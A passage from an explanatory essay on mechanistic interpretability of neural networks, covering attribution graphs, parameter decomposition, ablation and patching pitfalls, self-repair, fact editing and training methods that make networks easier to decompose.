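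One reason is that the replacement model is a rough copy. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. In Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Error nodes make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not tell what had triggered the model's refusal.

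Fixing the attention patterns causes a different problem, because the graph then doesn't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes this prediction, but it omits the important step, where attention goes to that "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for the correct option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

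*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to include these in attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended work on these graphs.

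The replacement model may also match the original model's output through different steps. Cross-layer latents shorten the paths in a graph because one latent can replace several steps. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a missing country, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced them all to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model builds up the answer over several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved identically, and the usual sparsity penalties can encourage this. The evidence that this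 also happens in real language models is preliminary.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their replacement model predicts the effects of interventions on the original model. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

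### Dividing the weights

Transcoders replace part of a network with something new. *Parameter decomposition* keeps the network's own weights and divides them up. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum:

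θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component P has one entry for every weight in the network, but most of them may be zero. The components should be *faithful*, meaning that they add up to the original weights; *minimal*, meaning that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output for any given input; and *simple*, meaning that each involves few directions and few layers. Faithfulness here is stricter than it is for a circuit, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

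The layer with three features and two neurons shows how this works. Its first weight matrix has one column for each feature and is the sum of three matrices with one column each:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Component 2 | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
| Component 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Original weights | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

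When only the first feature is active, the second and third components multiply zeros, so deleting those two components doesn't change the layer's activations. The three components write to some of the same neurons, but each processes a different feature.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on a toy network like this one, with five features and two dimensions. The components it found pointed in almost the same directions as the true mechanisms, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too small. A second network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, one for each input. The method found a component for each function, even though each neuron helped to compute several of them. It also worked when the researchers split the 50 neurons between two layers, although more of the components then mixed two functions. Apollo Research, where the work was done,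 acknowledges that the experiments needed a lot of tuning.

#### From toy networks to a language model

The first method required too much computation for larger networks, because every component was as big as the network itself. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a more robust version that needs less computation, and tested it on slightly larger models. Their version divides the weights into small *subcomponents*, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). It trains a function to predict which subcomponents matter for a given input, rather than always selecting a fixed number.

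In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and others extended the approach to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, tiny by current standards. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average about 205 (2 per cent) mattered for any one token. Many subcomponents in the attention layers spanned several heads, which supports the suspicion that heads are the wrong units.

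The decomposition is still approximate. The original model's prediction error was 2.71, and the error was 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on. With only the important ones switched on, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had already reached an error in that range after about 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

### Six parts or 150?

The new version also uses a stricter test of whether a part matters. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. A researcher who removes both sees no change and may conclude that neither matters, but removing only one changes the score by 3. The 2026 method therefore requires that removing the supposedly unimportant parts does little damage, whether they are removed fully or partly and in any combination. Since there are too many combinations to try them all, an automatic search called an *adversary*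 looks for the ones that do the most damage.

This made a large difference for the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. A search without the adversary for the smallest circuit that still predicted "her" found six subcomponents. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. These six alone raised the probability of "her" to 0.90.

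The six-subcomponent circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, which is a reason to doubt the explanation. When an adversary could switch on other parts of the network, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce "her" when the rest of the network is switched off, but they don't suppress the parts that would predict other words. When the circuit had to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" under attack was 0.44.

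Earlier circuits may have been too small for the same reason, since researchers usually tested them by removing everything else at once. But 150 may not be the right number either, because an adversary can combine the slight interference from many unused parts into a large effect that would never occur in practice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* accepts that complete resistance to such attacks may be undesirable, and the decomposition as a whole is far from achieving it. The adversary changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 (where 0 means no change) after 20 steps of searching, and by 40 after 320 steps.

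Circuits that hold up under at least moderate attack are useful because adding other parts of the network back does not disturb them, so researchers can combine circuits for different inputs into a larger explanation. Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate component for every sentence in the network's training data. It would reproduce every output as a list of answers, with no relation to how the network works.

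### Clusters, masks and shared parts

To find a circuit, researchers start from a behaviour and look for the parts of the network that produce it. They can also ask whether the network as a whole divides into modules.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the connections between neurons. They looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside and weak ones outside, much as near-decomposability requires. Their measure, the *normalised cut*, divides the strength of the connections leaving each group by the total strength of its members' connections, and sums these ratios. For the two pairs of objects that exchange heat, the ratio is 0.04/2.04 for each pair, so the normalised cut is about 0.04. If the coupling across pairs were as strong as the coupling inside them, the ratio would be 4/6 for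 each pair and the normalised cut would be 1.33.

Trained networks were typically easier to divide than networks with random starting weights, and often easier than networks with the same weights shuffled. So training tends to produce some grouping. But the comparison does not show that the groups are nearly independent or have distinct functions. Grouping neurons can also miss modules that consist of directions. In the layer where two neurons store *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, both neurons would connect to whatever uses *a* and whatever uses *b*, although *a* and *b* are separate quantities.

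Masks connect modules to functions more directly. For *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that switched off as many as possible while preserving a particular function. They found that networks often used different weights for different functions, but also tended to use separate weights for the same function when it applied to different inputs. A network trained to add two pairs of numbers, for example, shared few weights between the two sums. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found more encouraging evidence for decomposition in vision and language tasks that combine simpler subtasks. They could often ablate the subnetwork for one subtask and the network would still perform the others.

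Language models reuse parts between some tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared the circuit for the indirect-object task with the circuit for answering questions about the colour of an object in a list. In a larger version of GPT-2, the two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. The model answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, but adjusting four heads to behave more as they did in the indirect-object circuit raised this to 93.7 per cent. The shared heads therefore seem to play similar roles in both tasks.

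Closely related prompts can also have different circuits. When the researchers changed "princess" to "prince" and "her" to "his", the circuit went from 150 subcomponents to 160, and the two circuits shared 95 at the same positions in the sentence. The shared subcomponents included those that respond to the verb "lost", while those that represent femaleness were absent from the new circuit, as expected. Some of the remaining differences may come from the search for circuits, which can find different sets of subcomponents.

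### A component system or an integrated one?

Parts of a component system keep their functions when their surroundings change. The California latents did so when researchers moved them to the Dallas prompt, as did many heads in the indirect-object and colour tasks. The frequencies in the modular addition network are a clearer case, because each works separately until the final sum.

Another experiment in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* allows a small test of whether two parts act independently. The model had to close an angle bracket, and gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent reduced this to 0.158, and removing another reduced it to 0.243. The first removal therefore divides the odds by 6.4, and the second divides them by 3.8. If the two effects are independent, removing both subcomponents should divide the odds by about 24, leaving a probability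 of 0.048. The measured probability was 0.046. In this case, the effects of removing each subcomponent alone are enough to predict the effect of removing both, though this is only one prompt and both subcomponents act fairly close to the output.

The 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit show that a prediction involves many parts, some of which suppress other predictions. This does not establish integration, because it does not show that any part changes its function. A component system can also have many interacting parts, like the strongly coupled objects that exchange heat. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against small, self-contained circuits than against parts with stable functions.

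Attention is a better place to look for integration. Suppose a latent for "Sally" has an activation of 2, and an attention head passes on 90 per cent of it when the word before "Sally" matches the current word and 10 per cent otherwise. The latent then contributes 1.8 or 0.2, depending on a different latent. An attribution graph with fixed attention would show whichever number applied to its prompt as the strength of a simple connection. Features that control attention in this way change the conditions under which other features work, so a network could be integrated even without feedback. If only a few features control each attention pattern, researchers may still be able to manage this dependence by listing the relevant contexts.

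The evidence that networks are component systems is strongest in narrow domains, and for parts such as latents or subcomponents rather than neurons. It is much weaker for whole models. Most detailed circuits cover single prompts or simple tasks, and Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs from the minority of cases in which the method worked. Ameisen and colleagues also found that latents often have narrower functions than they appear to. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve, so any latent that promotes "during" in one of these prompts is inactive in at least one of the others.

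## Does disabling a part show what it does?

Much of the evidence for circuits comes from switching off parts of a network. If removing an attention head lowers the score of the right answer, researchers usually conclude that the head contributes to that answer, and often that its function is to produce the answer or carry out some step towards it. Either conclusion can be false even if the drop in the score is real.

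### Spark plugs as "sputter suppressors"

A spark plug ignites the fuel in a car engine. If a mechanic removes one, the engine sputters, and it sputters more with each further plug she removes. By the reasoning above, the function of a spark plug would be to stop engines from sputtering. The psychologist Richard Gregory used this comparison in 1962 to criticise studies that inferred what a brain region does from the effects of removing it.

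*Reductionism and its heuristics* (Wimsatt, 2006) lists several errors of this kind, called *functional localisation fallacies*. The spark plug illustrates the most general one, in which a researcher treats whatever the damaged system does or fails to do as a function of the missing part. The most obvious change after damage may not be the most important, because the part may matter more for something the researcher did not test or something the system protects well against disturbance.

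Another fallacy is to assume that each part has one function and each function has one part. Biologists thought haemoglobin's function was to carry oxygen, and for a long time they overlooked a region of the molecule that helps to transport a form of nitric oxide. An experiment can also show that one part is necessary without revealing the other parts that contribute to the same function, because those are present in every trial. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan similarly warned in 1916 that when he called a trait the product of a particular gene, he meant only that the trait was the gene's "most conspicuous effect".

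Another fallacy is to overlook damage that the researchers' own intervention causes, as when marking wild animals to count them affects the animals' chances of survival. Yet another is to start from the wrong idea of what the whole system is for. Gregory illustrated this by jokingly asking whether a car's exhaust pipe could be a hair-dryer.

In a 1997 article in *Evolution and Cognition*, Wimsatt says that each of these inferences works well in sufficiently simple cases. The problem is that researchers also use them without knowing how simple the case is.

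### What the rest of the system does after the damage

Suppose a researcher measures a part's importance as the system's score with the part minus its score without it. This difference comes from both the loss of what the part was doing and any change in what the remaining parts do.

In a component system that is also nearly decomposable, the other parts work much as before when one is removed, so the resulting change in behaviour mostly reflects the missing part. In an integrated system, removing one part changes the conditions under which the others work, so the change in behaviour also includes all their responses. For example, someone who knew only that the mutant yeast fails to grow on glucose might think that the missing inhibition speeds up growth, when its function is to slow a reaction.

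*Emergence in the brain, Part I* observes that much of neuroscience, including research on brain damage, proceeds as if the brain were nearly decomposable. Engineered systems are often built that way. Wimsatt notes in *Evolution and Cognition* that designers commonly list the functions a machine needs and make a separate part for each. He thinks a neat match between parts and functions is very unlikely in organisms, because combining several functions in one part can make a system more economical and reliable, and evolution presumably favours both. Training a neural network doesn't particularly favour keeping functions separate either.

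Still, a car engine is a component system, and the spark plug inference fails there too. When parts interact weakly, the measured difference is a better guide to how much a part contributes, but it doesn't show how to describe that contribution.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

One way to test a method is to use it on a system people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The simulation reproduced all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The paper treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

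They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors form small circuits that do things like adding two binary digits, and a game fails to start if it needs a circuit that the damage has broken.

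Recording the transistors' activity was no better a guide to what they do. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a nerve cell might seem tuned to brightness. But the five examples Jonas and Kording showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method for inferring influences between regions of the chip found some real ones, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

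The result is striking because a microprocessor is a very clear example of a component system. An engineer can test each transistor on its own and work out what the chip will do from the wiring. The experiment failed because the behaviours it tested did not match the parts it disabled. Starting a game takes many operations, and the natural parts for explaining it are adders and registers, each made of many transistors. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step.

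This objection also applies to language models. Predicting the indirect object of a sentence may be more like starting Donkey Kong than like adding two digits. However, researchers can make a network perform narrow tasks far more easily than neuroscientists can isolate a single operation in a brain. The chip experiment was also limited, because the simulation only started the games, without anyone playing them. Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from processors to brains.

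### Two opposite patterns of damage

Neuropsychologists get stronger evidence from two patients with opposite impairments than from one impaired patient. If one patient can do task A but not task B, B might just be harder. But if another patient can do B but not A, difficulty alone cannot explain both results. This pattern is called a *double dissociation*, and researchers have often taken it as evidence that separate mechanisms perform the two tasks. In reading, for example, they used such cases to argue for one route that looks up whole words and another that works from their parts.

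Bechtel accepts that connectionist models undermine this inference. He cites models by Plaut and colleagues (1996) in which damage to a single network produces double dissociations, so the pattern does not by itself establish totally separate pathways. Plaut's earlier paper, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), analysed a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some damage impaired its pronunciation of abstract words more than concrete ones, and other damage did the reverse, although no component was reserved for either kind of word.

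Bechtel replies that such networks produce opposite deficits because their parts do different things. In Plaut's network, damage to the connections leading to word meanings mainly affected abstract words, while severe damage to the units that cleaned up those meanings mainly affected concrete words. The two parts do different jobs, but neither job is "reading abstract words" or "reading concrete words".

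The same thing happens on a small scale in the layer that represents three features with two neurons. Ablating one neuron removed the first feature, while ablating the other only made the second and third indistinguishable. This is a perfect double dissociation between detecting the first feature and telling the other two apart. Yet the layer has no separate store for each task, because the first neuron also helps to represent the second and third features. The two neurons do have different roles, as Bechtel would expect. A double dissociation is therefore reasonable evidence that two damaged parts differ, but much weaker evidence of what either part does.

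Critics of double dissociations, led by Guy van Orden, also argued that the search for a pure case may never end, because such a case requires a patient who is impaired on one task and not at all on the other. Bechtel agrees that this is a serious point about method.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Damage to a brain is hard to interpret partly because other regions can take over. Something similar happens in language models when a part is disabled: other parts can compensate within a single run, without further training.

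Wang, Variengien and colleagues found this kind of compensation while studying the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads were mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled all three together, the model's margin for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent. Other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead. The researchers identified eight of these and called them backup heads.

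One possible explanation for self-repair was *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off some activations and so favours networks with backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. When an attention layer was ablated while the model recalled facts, a later attention layer often compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. So dropout is not necessary for self-repair. The experiments also suggested that layers are fairly loosely coupled, because ablating one typically affected only a few later ones.

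Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated individual heads, but it was imperfect and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes the model overcorrected. Part of the repair came from a change in the final normalisation's scale rather than from backup components, and this change alone could restore up to 30 per cent of the head's direct effect.

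Another part of self-repair comes from components that suppress earlier guesses. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's score if earlier layers predict the word and it has appeared in the text. If a researcher ablates the head that made the prediction, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the word's score falls by less than expected. The suppressing head is following the same rule on a different input, rather than taking on a new job. The paper attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

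### Why importance depends on what else is present

A model with two components shows how compensation affects an ablation experiment. Component P adds 3 to the score, and component B adds whatever is needed to bring the score up to 3.

| Components in place | P adds | B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| P only | 3 | – | 3 |
| B only | – | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | – | – | 0 |

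Removing either P or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested one component at a time would give both an importance of zero, although the score depends entirely on having at least one of them. If she removed B first, P's importance would be 3. Averaging over the two orders of removal gives each component 1.5, but this hides the fact that only P contributes in a normal run.

Repair in real models is usually partial. If B makes up 70 per cent of any shortfall, the score without P is 2.1, so P appears to contribute 0.9 instead of 3. An ablation then underestimates P's contribution by an amount that depends entirely on B.

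This is a problem for inferring what a part does from ablation, but not necessarily for decomposition. Anyone who had studied B separately and learned its rule could predict every row of the table, so the model is composed by Levins's test. But researchers studying real networks often use ablation to discover what the parts do, before they know any such rules.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If a function is confined to one part of a network, finding that part should help someone change the function. The best-known test of this idea concerns facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle."

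Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called *causal tracing* in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first ran a language model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They repeated this noisy run many times, each time restoring a single activation from the first run, to see which ones made "Seattle" likely again.

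Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 of these points. MLPs contributed much more than attention at this position. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and developed a way to change a fact by adjusting the weights of one of these MLPs. The edits often worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

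*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the edits worked best where tracing had found the fact. For the standard task of replacing one fact with another, the tracing results gave no useful information about which layer to edit. They helped slightly with one variant of the task, but taking them into account as well as the choice of layer explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation in success. Some layers were good places to edit almost regardless of where a particular fact seemed to be.

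#### Does this refute the tracing?

One reply is that tracing and editing test different things. Suppose a middle layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". Changing a different layer so that it adds 5 to the score for "Paris" will make the model answer "Paris", while the original fact remains where it was. Successful editing shows that a layer can influence the answer, but not that the layer held the answer beforehand, so poor agreement with editing doesn't prove that tracing was wrong.

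This reply saves causal tracing but removes the support that successful edits seemed to give it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations and found a case in which edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as adjusting the entire model. They concluded that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

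Causal tracing has its own weakness, because restoring an activation can bring back the answer even if information only passes through it and the weights that supplied that information are elsewhere. In a chain of layers, restoring any layer's activation that carries all of the information will work equally well.

More detailed localisation does seem to help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to change when removing or replacing facts. Some methods chose the components that most affected the output. Another chose those that looked facts up, according to an analysis of the intermediate steps of recall. Editing the lookup components produced changes that held up better when the question was rephrased, and made the removed facts harder for the model to relearn. The methods differed in whether they changed the stored fact or just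 covered it up, which a single test prompt would not reveal.

### What should replace the missing part?

In Evolution and Cognition, Wimsatt considers defining how functional a part is by how much its presence raises the probability that the system achieves its purpose. He sees two obstacles. Physically removing a part disturbs its neighbours. Imagining it missing leaves countless ways to fill in the rest of the situation, and they may give different answers.

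Computer simulation removes most of the first obstacle, but not the second. A neuron in a running network always has some activation, so a researcher who "removes" it has to replace that activation with another number. Suppose a neuron's activation, a, is always between 9 and 11, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − 8), so its output is normally between 1 and 3. If the researcher sets the first neuron to its average of 10, the second outputs 2, but if she sets it to zero, the second outputs 0, which never happens in normal use. Some of the resulting harm comes from this abnormal value rather than from the loss of information.

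An average activation can be just as unnatural. In the idealised circle of weekdays, the seven points average to the centre, which represents no day. Replacing Monday's activation with this average may give later layers an input that never occurred in training. Copying in Thursday's activation avoids that problem, but it tests what happens when the model has the wrong day rather than no day.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise to the input, as in causal tracing, with swapping in a similar word, and found that the two methods could point to different components. They preferred swapping words because noise may push the model into states where it does not behave normally, which is the computational version of the damage Wimsatt warned about.

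### A pathway that the network never uses

Patching a direction in activation space can give especially convincing but wrong evidence about what that direction does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that the patch can change the output as expected even though the network doesn't use that direction to carry the information. A *subspace* is a direction, or a set of directions, in activation space.

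Their simplest example is a network with one input x and three hidden neurons. The neurons and the output are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The first neuron also carries x but does not affect the output. The second neuron could affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is a dormant pathway.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and patches in part of the activation from a run with x = 5. She replaces only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two neurons.

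| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run with x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First run with the direction patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and have the same h₂. Patching along the combined direction splits this difference between the two neurons, adding 2 to each. The second neuron is now active for the first time, and it brings the output to exactly 5. The researcher would conclude that the direction carries x, although x normally reaches the output through a neuron that she didn't patch.

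Disabling the direction would not expose the mistake. Removing everything along it turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes 0. The direction therefore seems both sufficient to change the answer and necessary for producing it. But h₂ has taken a value it never has in either normal run, which reveals the illusion. If the researcher holds h₂ at zero and patches only h₁, the output stays at 1.

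Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They also linked it to fact editing, since changing one MLP's weights can work by activating a pathway of this kind. That would help explain why facts can be edited in places where tracing does not find them. They did not reject subspace patching altogether, and described a direction in the indirect-object circuit that passed their checks because earlier work had shown where to look.

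In *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and correct. They attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the patches. The arithmetic of the toy example still holds, and it proves that a successful patch is not enough to show what a part does. The dispute is about how often such illusions occur in practice and how to recognise them. An activation that is rare in the tested prompts may be common elsewhere, so whether a pathway is dormant depends partly on the choice of data.

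### Experiments that support a location better

Self-repair calls for removing parts together as well as separately. For two parts, a simple measure of how they depend on each other is

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

For components P and B, this is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3, which reveals the backup that ablating each component alone did not. When an interaction is close to zero, the separate results are easier to trust. However, the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Researchers can narrow the search by starting with parts whose activity changes when another part is missing, or by using an adversary, as in the search for the princess circuit.

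Ablation tests whether a part is necessary for an answer, while causal tracing, which restores one activation to a damaged run, tests whether the part is sufficient given everything the damage left intact. If an answer requires two parts together, removing either one destroys it, but neither can restore it alone. If either part can produce the answer, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who uses both tests can distinguish a backup from a part that has no role, and a part that is needed but not enough from one that can produce the answer alone.

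As the dormant pathway shows, both tests can fail if the intervention creates activations that the network doesn't normally have. Researchers can reduce this risk by using values from real inputs, checking that the combined result stays within the usual range, and patching a direction's components separately. Wang and Veitch's result suggests repeating the intervention at random locations, with the same amount of optimisation, as a further control. If those interventions work equally well, the success of the original is not evidence that its location is special.

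To describe a part's function, a researcher still needs behaviours that isolate one operation, and a prediction that would be wrong if the part did something else. Moving the latents for California into a prompt about Texas was a test of this kind, because the researchers predicted a particular new answer, not just a worse one. Jonas and Kording mention the more demanding standard of describing a part's inputs, outputs and the operation between them accurately enough for a synthetic replacement to take its place. The handmade curve detectors came close to meeting it. A replacement that also worked inside the original network, on images the researchers had not used to design it, would be better evidence of what the part does than experiments that only disable it.

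## Can networks be trained to be easier to decompose?

Some of the dependence in a network comes from its task. For example, no network can compute exclusive or (XOR) by adding one number for each input. But a task doesn't determine how a network arranges its neurons. A layer can hold two quantities, *a* and *b*, in separate neurons, or it can hold *a* + *b* in one neuron and *a* − *b* in another.

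If no ReLU follows, both arrangements give the same outputs, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. Writing *a* and *b* into separate neurons and reading them out again takes four connections, each with a weight of 1. The mixed version takes eight, each of which can have a size of about 0.71. Many training procedures penalise the sum of the squared weights, but that sum is 4 in both cases. A penalty on the number of connections would favour separate neurons. Some of the mixing in trained networks could therefore be there only because training doesn't penalise it.

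### Does training reward stable subassemblies?

In Simon's watchmaker parable, stable subassemblies are useful because interruptions destroy unfinished work. But researchers can stop gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, at any point and continue later from the saved weights without losing anything.

A network that learns one task and then trains only on another faces something closer to Simon's interruptions. The new adjustments can destroy what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic interference. Keeping the tasks in separate parts of the network would protect the first one, which Bechtel counts among the advantages of modular networks. But developers usually mix many kinds of examples throughout training, which removes much of this pressure towards modularity.

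### Networks that compete for examples

Designers can supply the pressure themselves. In the modular system of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991), separate networks competed to learn a "what" task and a "where" task. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a later version. Three expert networks, with 36, 18 and no hidden units, receive an image of one of nine objects in one of nine places. A gating network gives each expert a share *g* of the output, and the shares add up to 1:

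y = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + g₃y₃

During training, each expert receives credit in proportion to *g*·exp(−*e*²/2σ²), where *g* is its gating share, *e* is its error and σ sets the scale. Training corrects each expert in proportion to its error times its credit, and moves its gating share towards its credit. Suppose two experts have equal shares and errors of 1 and 3, and σ is 1. The first gets 98 per cent of the credit, so its correction is proportional to 0.98 and the second's to only 0.05, although the second made the larger error. The first expert improves on examples of this kind and gains a larger gating share for them, while the second can still learn something else.

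Although one large expert could have learned both tasks, the experts always divided them as in the earlier system. However, the gating network received a signal specifying the task, so it didn't have to learn that there were two.

In a second experiment, which gave the system less help, six experts had to control a simulated robot arm carrying various loads. The gating network received the identity of each load but not its mass. Different experts came to handle different ranges of mass, such as light, medium and heavy. The system also learned significantly faster than a single network, so dividing the task helped in this case. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, reported that the same approach divided a vowel discrimination task into subtasks that very simple networks could solve.

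Some language models use *mixtures of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many expert blocks. Developers use them mainly to save computation, and typically train the router to use the experts about equally. That can make it harder for each expert to specialise in one task, because tasks such as closing a bracket and translating Latin don't occur equally often. Each expert is also an ordinary dense network, so its neurons can still mix many functions.

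#### Experts the size of a feature

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) shrink the experts to single directions. Their ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before every MLP, with many more directions than the activations have dimensions. For each token, the bottleneck passes on only a few directions that match the activation well. This resembles an SAE, but the MLP receives only the bottleneck's output, so it can't use any part of the activation that those directions miss.

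The directions are fixed in advance. A formula turns each direction's number into a pattern of plus and minus signs, which saves the memory that a huge learned list would take up. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, no two directions can overlap by more than about 0.045, compared with 0.5 in the layer that represents three features with two neurons.

Mack and colleagues report that, in tests of absorption, steering and precise interventions, the ParityTransformer's features did better than those of SAEs trained on ordinary transformers. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took 20 billion training tokens to reach about the same prediction error that an ordinary transformer of that size reached after 3 billion. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as it does for an ordinary model with similar abilities.

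Even with this design, some concepts still shared a direction, because positive and negative activations of the same direction usually represented unrelated concepts. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* similarly paired features in opposite directions.

### Setting most weights to zero

A more drastic method limits the connections themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Having so few connections discourages a network from spreading a concept over more neurons than necessary.

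To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with all other activations fixed at their averages. Circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same overall prediction error. Removing the circuit from a sparse model also badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

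One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Suppose it outputs two brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so it correctly outputs two. If the list grows to 20 tokens with no new brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly outputs one. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the complete model would fail on long lists, and it did.

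#### Are the small circuits real?

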